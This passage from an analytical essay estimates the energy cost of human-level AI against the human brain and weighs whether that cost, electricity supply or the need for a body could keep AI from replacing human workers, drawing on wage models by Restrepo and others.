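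The other claim is that engineers have no search comparable to evolution's. Repeating that search in full would certainly take a great deal of energy. Winfield's *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution* sets an upper bound on the energy needed by adding up all the energy that plants and other photosynthesising organisms have captured, about $5.7\times10^{12}$ exajoules (1 EJ is $10^{18}$ J). Humanity used 539 EJ in 2010, so this total would last more than ten billion years at that rate.

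For a lower bound, Winfield counts only our direct ancestors, in seven stages from single cells to hominids. For each stage, he multiplies the energy an individual uses before it reproduces by the number of generations and the size of the population. His mammals, for example, use 73,000 kJ each, over 750 million generations of 10,000 animals:

$$7.3\times10^{7}\ \text{J} \times 7.5\times10^{8} \times 10^{4} \approx 5.5\times10^{20}\ \text{J} = 550\ \text{EJ}.$$

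Winfield's table gives 5,475 EJ for this stage, which is ten times too high, as are the other six entries. His total of about 8,000 EJ should therefore be about 790 EJ, or a year and a half of energy use at the 2010 rate. But this is a very loose lower bound, because he assumes only 1,000 hominids alive at a time and leaves out everything our ancestors ate. The hundred billion people who have ever lived used more than 9,000 EJ alone, at the rate assumed earlier. Winfield thinks we can't know how much of the rest of life on Earth was necessary to produce us.

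Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which *Biological Anchors* discusses, forecast when transformative AI would arrive by comparing AI training with several biological processes, including evolution. To estimate evolution's computation, she multiplied the computation in all the nervous systems alive at a typical moment by the time since nervous systems appeared, and got about $10^{41}$ FLOP. A chip that uses half a picojoule per operation would need $5\times10^{28}$ J for this, or about 90 million years of the world's energy use. Cotra did not expect developers to need that much computation, and her report gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052.

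Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's 2012 estimate ranged from $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$ FLOP/s, sustained for a year. They also warned against reading too much into evolution's success. Intelligent beings will always find that evolution produced them, however unlikely that was, because planets where it failed have no observers. The true search might include a great many such planets.

Artificial evolution takes less energy, but it has produced little so far. Winfield describes evolving a controller of about 100 artificial neurons for a simple robot. Running 1,000 generations of 100 simulated robots on a PC takes 10 hours and 2.5 kWh. He suggests that testing a creature with as many synapses as a human would take $10^{10}$ to $10^{12}$ times as much energy. If 1,000 generations of 100 were still enough, the total would be 25 to 2,500 TWh, or roughly 80 to 8,000 times the estimate for training Grok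 4. Winfield expects the real figure to be far higher, because complex creatures take longer to test and have to evolve alongside others. However, he was arguing against the hope that advanced AI could be created mostly through artificial evolution, and today's leading systems come from a different method.

### Shortcuts to what evolution found

Developers train networks by following a gradient, which shows how the error would change if each weight were slightly larger or smaller. Natural selection gets much less information from each trial, since a whole life yields little more than a count of offspring. Testing the weights of a billion-weight network one at a time would take a billion runs. The standard training method calculates which way to adjust all of them at once, using about three times the arithmetic of a single run (six operations per weight instead of two). Shuvaev and colleagues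 call evolution a slow and inefficient algorithm that works only because it tries enormous numbers of individuals in parallel over hundreds of millions of years. They used gradients even for the part of their experiment that stood in for evolution.

Recent frontier training runs use about $10^{26}$ operations, a thousand trillion times fewer than Cotra's estimate for evolution. This comparison overstates gradient descent's advantage, because evolution also had to find the brain's architecture and its way of learning. In AI, human researchers supply both, so the energy used in their failed experiments should be counted too.

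A second way to avoid repeating evolution's search is to copy its results. Convolutional networks, which transformed image recognition, were partly inspired by the visual cortex. Researchers have now mapped the whole brain of a fruit fly, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Zador and colleagues think a coarse working model of a mouse brain is feasible within five years, and a functional model of a human brain in about twenty. They caution that a wiring map alone doesn't produce behaviour. A software copy also wouldn't inherit the brain's low power use, as the mouse simulation behind Stiefel and Coggan's estimate shows.

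Language models learn from text, which records much of what people have discovered since they began to write. The genome carries none of that knowledge. Developers can also copy everything a model has learned into its successor. For a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights, that is 70 GB, about 90 times the capacity of the human genome.

These shortcuts don't work equally well for every ability. Zador quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote that the brain's sensory and motor regions encode a billion years of experience, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. If so, evolution's head start is largest in seeing and moving and smallest in the work people do at desks. Progress in AI fits this pattern. In 2019 Zador wrote that artificial networks could not approach the language or reasoning of a four-year-old. In 2026 he and his colleagues wrote that language models pass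 professional exams and solve open problems in mathematics, but that no machine can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen.

The claim that engineers have no shortcut is false for much written work but still plausible for physical skill. The shortcuts make it easier to find a system with the right abilities, but none guarantees that the system will use little power. Its energy use depends on its size and hardware.

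### Birds, planes and brains

Kokotajlo objects more generally to reasoning from evolution, arguing that it favours efficient, complicated designs even where simple, wasteful ones would work. He illustrates this with flight. A bird's wings provide lift, thrust and steering together, powered by the seeds and insects it eats. Aircraft designers instead attached an engine to a fixed wing and burned a lot of fuel. It would have been wrong to infer from the wing's efficient, complicated design that engineers could not achieve flight.

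Zador uses the same comparison to argue the opposite. A plane can fly faster and carry more than any bird, he says, but it can't swoop silently from a tree to catch a mouse. He thinks that what people call general intelligence is a specialised set of human abilities, and that only a machine built much like a brain could match them. This has become harder to believe since 2019, because language models share only a few broad features with the brain, yet now do much of the written work that his argument would have reserved for brain-like machines.

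Cannell agreed with most of Kokotajlo's argument. He expected the first human-level systems to run on GPUs and to be about a hundred times less energy-efficient than the brain, but still worth having. Both thought that a billionfold gap would make such systems impractical and that a thousandfold gap would not. But Cannell expected energy to matter more as ordinary chips stop improving. He thought designs that put memory and processing in the same place would then outperform others, so AI hardware would come to resemble the brain. Kokotajlo doubted that energy was scarce enough for chip designers to make efficiency their top priority.

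Kokotajlo's argument is a strong case that human-level AI is possible, but it gives little reason to expect that AI to be efficient. If engineers usually start with simple, wasteful designs, the first machines with human abilities will probably use more energy than human brains do. How much more has to be measured. On professional tasks, GLM 5.2 used about three times as much energy per success as the brain, well below Cannell's factor of a hundred.

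### Different constraints

Evolution and engineers also worked under different restrictions, so the best design for one need not suit the other. A brain has to build itself from the inside, as Sandberg puts it, out of cells with a particular kind of metabolism. Every intermediate version had to keep an animal alive, so selection could never start again with a new design. The brain also has to run on whatever food the animal can find, and when a person dies, whatever they learned but didn't teach or write down is lost.

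Cooling also limits how much power the brain can use. Blood flows through it at 750 to 1,000 ml a minute, so 20 W warms the blood by 0.3 to 0.4°C, while 1 kW would warm it by 16 to 21°C, which would be fatal. A machine can use pumps, fans and chilled water. It can also run far colder than a body, which lowers the minimum energy needed to erase a bit (the Landauer limit), but even an ideal refrigerator would use all the energy this saved.

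Chips have constraints that brains don't. A chip gives off so much heat for its area that it has to stay thin and flat, which leaves little room for memory near the circuits that do arithmetic. It can't grow new connections or repair itself. Manufacturers have to make it at a price customers will pay, and it has to run existing software. Its arithmetic also has to be dependable, whereas a brain keeps working when many of its synapses fail to pass on a spike. And customers want answers quickly. Engineers could save energy by making a chip's components as slow and noisy as neurons, but they would need an enormous number of components working in parallel to compensate, and a factory would have to make every one.

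## Whether human-level AI could exist and still not replace people

If human-level AI uses far more energy than the brain, this could keep it from replacing people in three ways:

- Each task could cost more than the wage of a person who does it.
- There could be too little electricity to run enough copies of the machine.
- The work could need a body, which has to carry its own energy supply.

### The break-even power

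Suppose a worker costs $30 an hour, electricity costs $0.10 per kWh, and a machine works at the same pace as the worker. The machine's electricity alone costs as much as the wage when it draws

$$\frac{\$30\ \text{per hour}}{\$0.10\ \text{per kWh}} = 300\ \text{kW},$$

which is the power of 15,000 brains. A machine that works ten times as fast could draw ten times as much, because the real limit is 300 kWh for each hour of human work it replaces. The limit is so high because the energy a brain uses in an hour, 0.02 kWh, would cost only a fifth of a cent as electricity.

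The employer also has to pay for chips and buildings. If the machine's total running cost is $m$ times its electricity bill, the break-even power falls to $300/m$ kW.

| Basis for the multiplier | $m$ | Break-even power | Equivalent in brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity is the only cost | 1 | 300 kW | 15,000 |
| Electricity is a tenth of the cost | 10 | 30 kW | 1,500 |
| An H100 that draws 1.26 kW and rents for an assumed $2.50 an hour | 20 | 15 kW | 750 |
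| GLM 5.2's costs in *Joules-to-GDP* | 160 | 1.9 kW | 94 |

The last multiplier is probably too high for a busy data centre, because the chips in that experiment sat idle while the model used its tools. An idle chip draws less power but costs just as much to rent.

The chip draws between 500 W and 1.5 kW if Carlsmith's central estimate of the computation needed is right. That is below the break-even power in every row, though only slightly in the last. At the top of his main range, the chip draws 50 to 150 kW, which is affordable only if electricity is nearly the whole cost. The 78 TW implied by Stiefel and Coggan's simulation would cost $7.8 billion an hour.

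Whether an AI costs less than a worker also depends on the wage and the price of electricity. At $0.20 per kWh, an AI drawing 36 kW, about as much power as 1,800 human brains, would cost about as much in electricity alone as a worker on the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour.

### Whether energy is a constraint at all

Steven Byrnes, who disputed Cannell's account of wires, did a similar sum. He first wrote that nobody would be bothered if a human-level server used 10,000 times as much power as a brain, because its electricity would still cost less than the local minimum wage, $14.25 an hour in Massachusetts. He had assumed a 12 W brain, which gives $12 an hour. A reader pointed out that with a 20 W brain the server would draw 200 kW and cost $18 an hour even at 9 cents per kWh. The reader had also received a quote of about 40 cents per kWh for power in a commercial data centre, with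 cooling and security included, and at that rate the server would cost $80 an hour. Byrnes changed 10,000 to 1,000:

$$20\ \text{W} \times 1{,}000 \times \$0.10\ \text{per kWh} = \$2\ \text{per hour}.$$

In the discussion under *Brain Efficiency*, Kokotajlo doubted that energy was a constraint because he had the impression that it made up less than 10% of the cost of computing, with hardware and facilities making up most of the rest. Cannell replied that a machine is only worth running if it can outcompete people. He put energy at about 0.1% of what a human worker costs, and concluded that a machine 10,000 times less energy-efficient than a person would not be viable.

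These positions are compatible, because energy limits how cheap AI can become well before it stops AI from competing with a salary. Electricity alone would cost more than a professional's wage only if a machine were thousands of times less efficient than a brain. Cannell had a stronger case when he said that energy would determine how soon the cost of human-level agents falls from $20,000 a year to $1,000. A machine that draws 1 kW all year uses about $880 of electricity, so its annual cost could not fall much below $1,000 unless it became more efficient.

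### Measured costs and the value of the work

In their experiment on professional tasks, Zeinali and colleagues valued each successful deliverable at the expert's recorded time multiplied by the median hourly wage in that occupation, and each failure at zero. The running cost in the table comes from published rental prices for the hardware. The electricity column assumes $0.10 per kWh, and every figure is an average per attempt.

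| Model | Value of output | Running cost | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | $74.19 | $1.92 | 1.2 cents |
| Qwen3.6-27B | about $68 | $4.12 | 1.4 cents |
| Gemma 4 31B | about $42 | $0.86 | 0.3 cents |
| GPT-OSS 120B | about $40 | $1.98 | 0.4 cents |
| GPT-OSS 20B | about $36 | $1.12 | 0.3 cents |

Electricity makes up less than 1% of the running cost for every model. GPT-OSS 120B used 68% less energy than GLM 5.2 but still cost 3% more to run, so a buyer comparing only prices would not notice the difference in energy use. Electricity would have to cost about $600 per kWh, 6,000 times the assumed price, to wipe out the value of GLM 5.2's work.

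The $74 stands in for what a customer would pay, and the running cost leaves out expert review, coordination and liability. Expert review would be the largest of these costs in many offices. In the earlier example of 100 tasks, a person spent 184 hours checking GLM 5.2's results and redoing its failures, compared with 320 hours doing the tasks without it. At $40 an hour, the work costs about $7,600 with GLM 5.2 and $12,800 without it, so the employer saves 40% of the money but almost no energy.

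Experts who already use AI are harder to undercut. When GLM 5.2 is compared with them, its net value falls from about $72 to $22 per task, which is still eleven times its running cost.

Today's prices may also understate what AI costs. According to Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026), AI developers' margins remain negative, and OpenAI was on course to burn $14 billion in 2026. A developer that sells below cost will eventually have to raise its prices. The $1.92 figure is based on hardware rental prices, so it doesn't depend on that subsidy, but it leaves out the cost of developing the model. Even if including development tripled the figure, the machine would cost less than $6.

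### Abilities that start out expensive

These models were doing work that machines can already do cheaply. The first machine that can do harder work might cost far more than a person. In *Discussion*, a response to a paper by the economist Pascual Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) say that many tasks would cost orders of magnitude more with AI than with people, and that this could delay automation for a long time after it becomes technically feasible.

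Their example is ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require working out and applying unfamiliar rules. In August 2025 the best AI score was 16%, compared with a human average of 62%, even though the models' cost per puzzle had risen more than a thousandfold. That score is over a year old, a long time in this field, but it shows that spending more on each attempt can bring little improvement.

The philosopher Toby Ord has raised a related worry about models that get their best results by computing for longer on each question. Unlike training costs, the cost of this extra computing recurs with every question. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts that the cost recurs but argues that the burden may not last, because the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly.

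Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or a factor of 13 a year. The table shows how long it would take for a machine to cost as little as a person at that rate and at two slower ones. The slowest rate assumes that costs fall only because chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, not because models improve.

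| Machine's starting cost, relative to a person | Costs fall 13-fold a year | Costs halve every year | Chips improve 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 11 months | 3.3 years | 7 years |
| 1,000 times | 2.7 years | 10 years | 21 years |
| 1 million times | 5.4 years | 20 years | 41 years |

If the fast trend held for professional work, a machine that cost a thousand times as much as a person to do a job would become cheaper than the person within three years. The trend may not hold as well there, because benchmark questions are easier to grade than most professional work and developers can tune small models to do well on benchmarks. The figures also track prices, which could have fallen partly because of cheaper hardware or thinner profit margins rather than lower energy use.

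Computer vision is an earlier case in which automation was feasible but often not worth buying. A 2024 analysis by Svanberg and colleagues, including Thompson, looked at tasks that vision systems could already do. Thompson and colleagues summarise it as finding that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation fell by half every year. Twenty years of halving cuts a cost a millionfold, so this presumably describes the tasks for which automation was initially most expensive relative to human labour.

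Energy is unlikely to explain a gap that large. A vision system typically has to be set up for one job, and if only one workshop needs that job done for a few minutes a day, the cost of building the system far exceeds the wages it saves. Language models have reduced this problem, because the same model can keep accounts for one customer and write code for another. The problem remains where a firm has to reorganise its records or procedures before the model is useful.

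### How many workers a gigawatt could replace

A machine that is cheap enough to replace one person may still use too much power for copies of it to replace a billion. Epoch AI put the total capacity of the world's AI data centres at about 30 GW at the end of 2025, which is about 9 watts for each of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers.

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, while a machine can run for all 8,766. One machine that works at a person's pace can therefore do the work of 4.4 people, if it always has something to do. The table includes this factor.

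| Power per machine | Workers replaced per GW | Workers replaced by 30 GW | Power to replace 3.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 W | 219 million | 6.6 billion | 16 GW |
| 1 kW | 4.4 million | 131 million | 800 GW |
| 100 kW | 44,000 | 1.3 million | 80,000 GW |

If AI were as efficient as the brain, about half of today's capacity could do all the world's cognitive work, even if every job were entirely cognitive. If AI needed 1 kW to do one person's work, today's capacity would cover less than 4% of the workforce, and replacing everyone would take 1.6 times the average electricity generation of the United States. At 100 kW, replacing everyone would take more than four times the energy humanity used in 2010, so AI could replace only a small group of very well-paid people.

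The power per machine affects the result much more than the other assumptions do, because it varies by a factor of 5,000 across the rows. If developers use two-thirds of their capacity for training and experiments, every figure for workers replaced falls by a factor of three. If the machines sat idle at night and at weekends, the figures would fall by a factor of 4.4.

Published estimates vary for the same reason:

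- The blog post *Compute as People* estimates that, even if language models could do every white-collar task, existing GPUs could replace only about 1% of the world's knowledge workers. Its starting point is the cost of software tasks that both people and models have done.
- Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* compares the tokens that GPT-5 could process in a day with the number a person effectively processes by reading, thinking and writing. It arrives at 7 million digital workers, but only for tasks that AI can already do.
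- Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an October 2026 estimate based on memory chips instead of power. The memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents based on efficient open models.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.9 GW, or 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Divided among the 7 million workers in the second estimate, that power comes to about 270 W each, or somewhat less if OpenAI kept part of its capacity for training.

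*Joules-to-GDP* gives an even lower figure for professional tasks. GLM 5.2 used 73 Wh for each hour of expert work it saved, or about 82 Wh with cooling and other building loads. At that rate, 30 GW could save as many hours as 1.6 billion people work. This estimate applies only to the kind of task in the benchmark, and it doesn't subtract the time people would need to check the results.

Capacity is also growing fast. OpenAI's capacity has roughly tripled every year since 2023, and Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest single site doubles every ten months. Going from 30 to 800 GW takes fewer than five doublings, although power stations and grids may not keep up with data centres for that long. Even without extra power, the 40% annual gain in chip efficiency would close the same gap in about ten years.

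Shiller considers how many AI systems with mind-like traits could exist by 2050. He concludes that computing is unlikely to be a hard limit, because chipmakers have met demand for half a century. He expects people's interest in such systems and comfort with them to matter more. His median projection consists mostly of companions and assistants, so it is less informative about a world in which employers want a billion machine workers at once.

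### Wages when computing is scarce

If computing is scarce, employers have to choose which work to give to machines. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) analyses that choice. It defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with some finite amount of computing. All such work could then be automated, but where automating a job takes a great deal of computing, it may be better to employ a person and use the chips for something else.

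In his model, the amount of any kind of work that gets done is

$$X = L + \frac{Q}{\alpha},$$

where $L$ is human labour, $Q$ is the computing assigned to that work, and $\alpha$ is the computing needed to replace one unit of human labour. Let $A$ be the output that the economy gains from one more unit of computing. A person who does this work frees $\alpha$ units for other uses, so once machines share the work, competition sets the wage at

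$$W = A\,\alpha.$$

Suppose that replicating a bookkeeper's work takes one H100, which rents for $2.50 an hour. At that rent, no employer would pay a bookkeeper more than $2.50 an hour, but the rent would rise. Today's 30 GW amounts to about 27 million H100-equivalents, far fewer than the number of workers they could replace, so employers who were paying bookkeepers $30 an hour would bid up the rent. If the work took a hundred H100s, the most an employer would pay a bookkeeper would be a hundred times as high at any given rent. On this model, people's pay depends on how much computing they save, so they gain from having efficient brains.

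As machine computing grows, people's share of total income shrinks. Using Carlsmith's estimate of $10^{15}$ FLOP/s per brain, 3.5 billion workers provide $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP/s, while 27 million H100s provide about $2.7 \times 10^{22}$. If machines could do every job, the model would still give people 99% of total income. After a 10,000-fold increase in machine computing, their share would be about 1%.

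Restrepo doesn't expect wages to collapse in absolute terms. If total pay fell below its pre-AGI level, he argues, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce goods the old way and earn what they used to. He concludes that workers as a group would be at least as well off as before, although some could be much worse off.

### The comparative-advantage argument

Some people are more hopeful and think scarce computing could leave work for humans. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, describe the common comparison in which people are to AGI as ants are to people. Even if AGI were that far ahead, trading with people could be worthwhile, because an AI that does one job has to give up another.

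In a hypothetical example, an hour of machine time produces $500 of drug research or $60 of bookkeeping, and a person produces $30 of bookkeeping in the same time. The machine is better at bookkeeping, but moving it from research would lose $440 an hour. The person keeps the job as long as there is enough valuable research to occupy every machine.

Restrepo accepts that computing has an opportunity cost, but thinks this division of labour breaks down because the supply of machines grows while the supply of people does not. As the amount of research grows and the amount of bookkeeping stays the same, another hour of research becomes less valuable and another hour of bookkeeping more so, until it is worth using machines for bookkeeping too. People can still work as bookkeepers, but a person who does half as much per hour as a machine then earns half the price of a machine-hour.

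This reasoning applies to what Restrepo calls bottleneck work, such as producing energy or moving goods, which the economy cannot keep growing without. Other work, such as hospitality and live performance, is supplementary. People might keep doing these jobs indefinitely because the economy can grow without more of them, but their pay would have to stay below the cost of automating the work.

Restrepo expects a gradual transition if computing is the limit, with employers first automating the tasks that need the least computing and workers moving to the rest. If computing is plentiful but nobody knows how to automate a job, wages can drop suddenly when somebody finds out. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, also rank tasks by the computing they require. They compare a world in which tasks can be arbitrarily complex with one in which the brain's finite capacity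 limits their complexity, and find that wages can change dramatically before machines can do everything.

The main weakness of the hopeful argument is that a job can pay a positive wage that is too low to live on. Restrepo acknowledges that his AI-free zone works only if people and machines don't compete for other scarce resources. Energy is one such resource. If a 1 kW machine earned $30 an hour and cost $2.50 an hour to rent, its operator could pay over $27 per kWh for electricity and still break even, far more than a household could afford. Restrepo replies that AGI would also help expand the supply of energy and land.

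Thompson and colleagues question his assumption that computing will keep growing without limit. For microprocessors, the annual improvement in performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. AI chips have improved much faster since, but if their progress also stalled, more computing would require proportionally more money, and firms might stop adding it while people were still cheaper for many jobs. They also doubt that workers would gain from a move from today's partial automation to full automation, because wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. They add that no amount of computing can replace people in some work, such as sport, because customers want a human to do it.

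### Work that needs a body

A data centre can draw on the grid, but a machine that walks around a building site has to carry its energy. People do this well because a kilogram of body fat stores about 9 kWh, enough to run a 100 W body for nearly four days.

Suppose a robot carries 10 kg of batteries that store 0.2 kWh per kilogram, and its motors and sensors draw 300 W. The 2 kWh lasts 6.7 hours. If the robot also carries a 500 W chip, the power that Carlsmith's central estimate implies, the batteries last 2.5 hours. With a 20 W computer, as efficient as a brain, they would last more than six hours. Brain-like efficiency therefore matters much more in a mobile robot than in an office, where the difference between 20 W and 500 W costs about 5 cents an hour.

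A robot can connect by radio to a data centre that does most of its computing. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel through optical fibre to a data centre 500 km away and back, while a person takes roughly 200 milliseconds to react to something they see. The robot would still need enough computing on board to keep its balance and to stop safely if the connection failed. Robots in fixed positions can plug into the mains, and mobile ones can swap batteries. Recharging 2 kWh costs only 20 cents, so short battery life mainly increases the number of batteries and robots an employer has to buy.

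Physical work might also take more computing than desk work. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, estimates that tasks such as handling objects take $10^{15}$ to $10^{18}$ FLOP/s, compared with $10^{11}$ to $10^{13}$ for reasoning by a language model. At the top of the range for physical tasks, the half-picojoule chip would draw 500 kW and drain the robot's battery in 14 seconds. That end of the range seems too high, because Bara attributes it partly to detailed physics simulations, which developers mostly run while training a robot, and because Carlsmith's $10^{15}$ already covers the parts of the brain that control movement.

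If physical work did need that much, the cost of electricity could determine whether automation is profitable. In his numerical example, Bara assumes the equivalent of 139 kWh per hour of physical work. That much electricity costs $14. With chips and buildings at ten times the electricity bill, the machine would cost $140 an hour, well above most manual wages.

Bara uses his figures to extend Restrepo's model. If output depends equally on cognitive and physical work, and only people can do the physical work, wages settle at half of all income no matter how much computing grows. In his example, computing grows by 22% a year, and machines take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after about 92.

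Those dates contain a mistake in the units. Bara gives the world's AI capacity as $10^{22}$ operations per second, then uses the same number as operations per year, which understates capacity by a factor of about 30 million. With the correction, there is already enough computing power for the cognitive work, and the wait for physical work falls from 92 years to 6. However, his example covers only a billion hours of labour a year, the work of 500,000 people. If all 3.5 billion workers did physical jobs, the corrected wait would be about 50 years. Better algorithms or more efficient chips would shorten the wait, but the robots would still have to be able to do the work, which Bara assumes they could with enough computing power.
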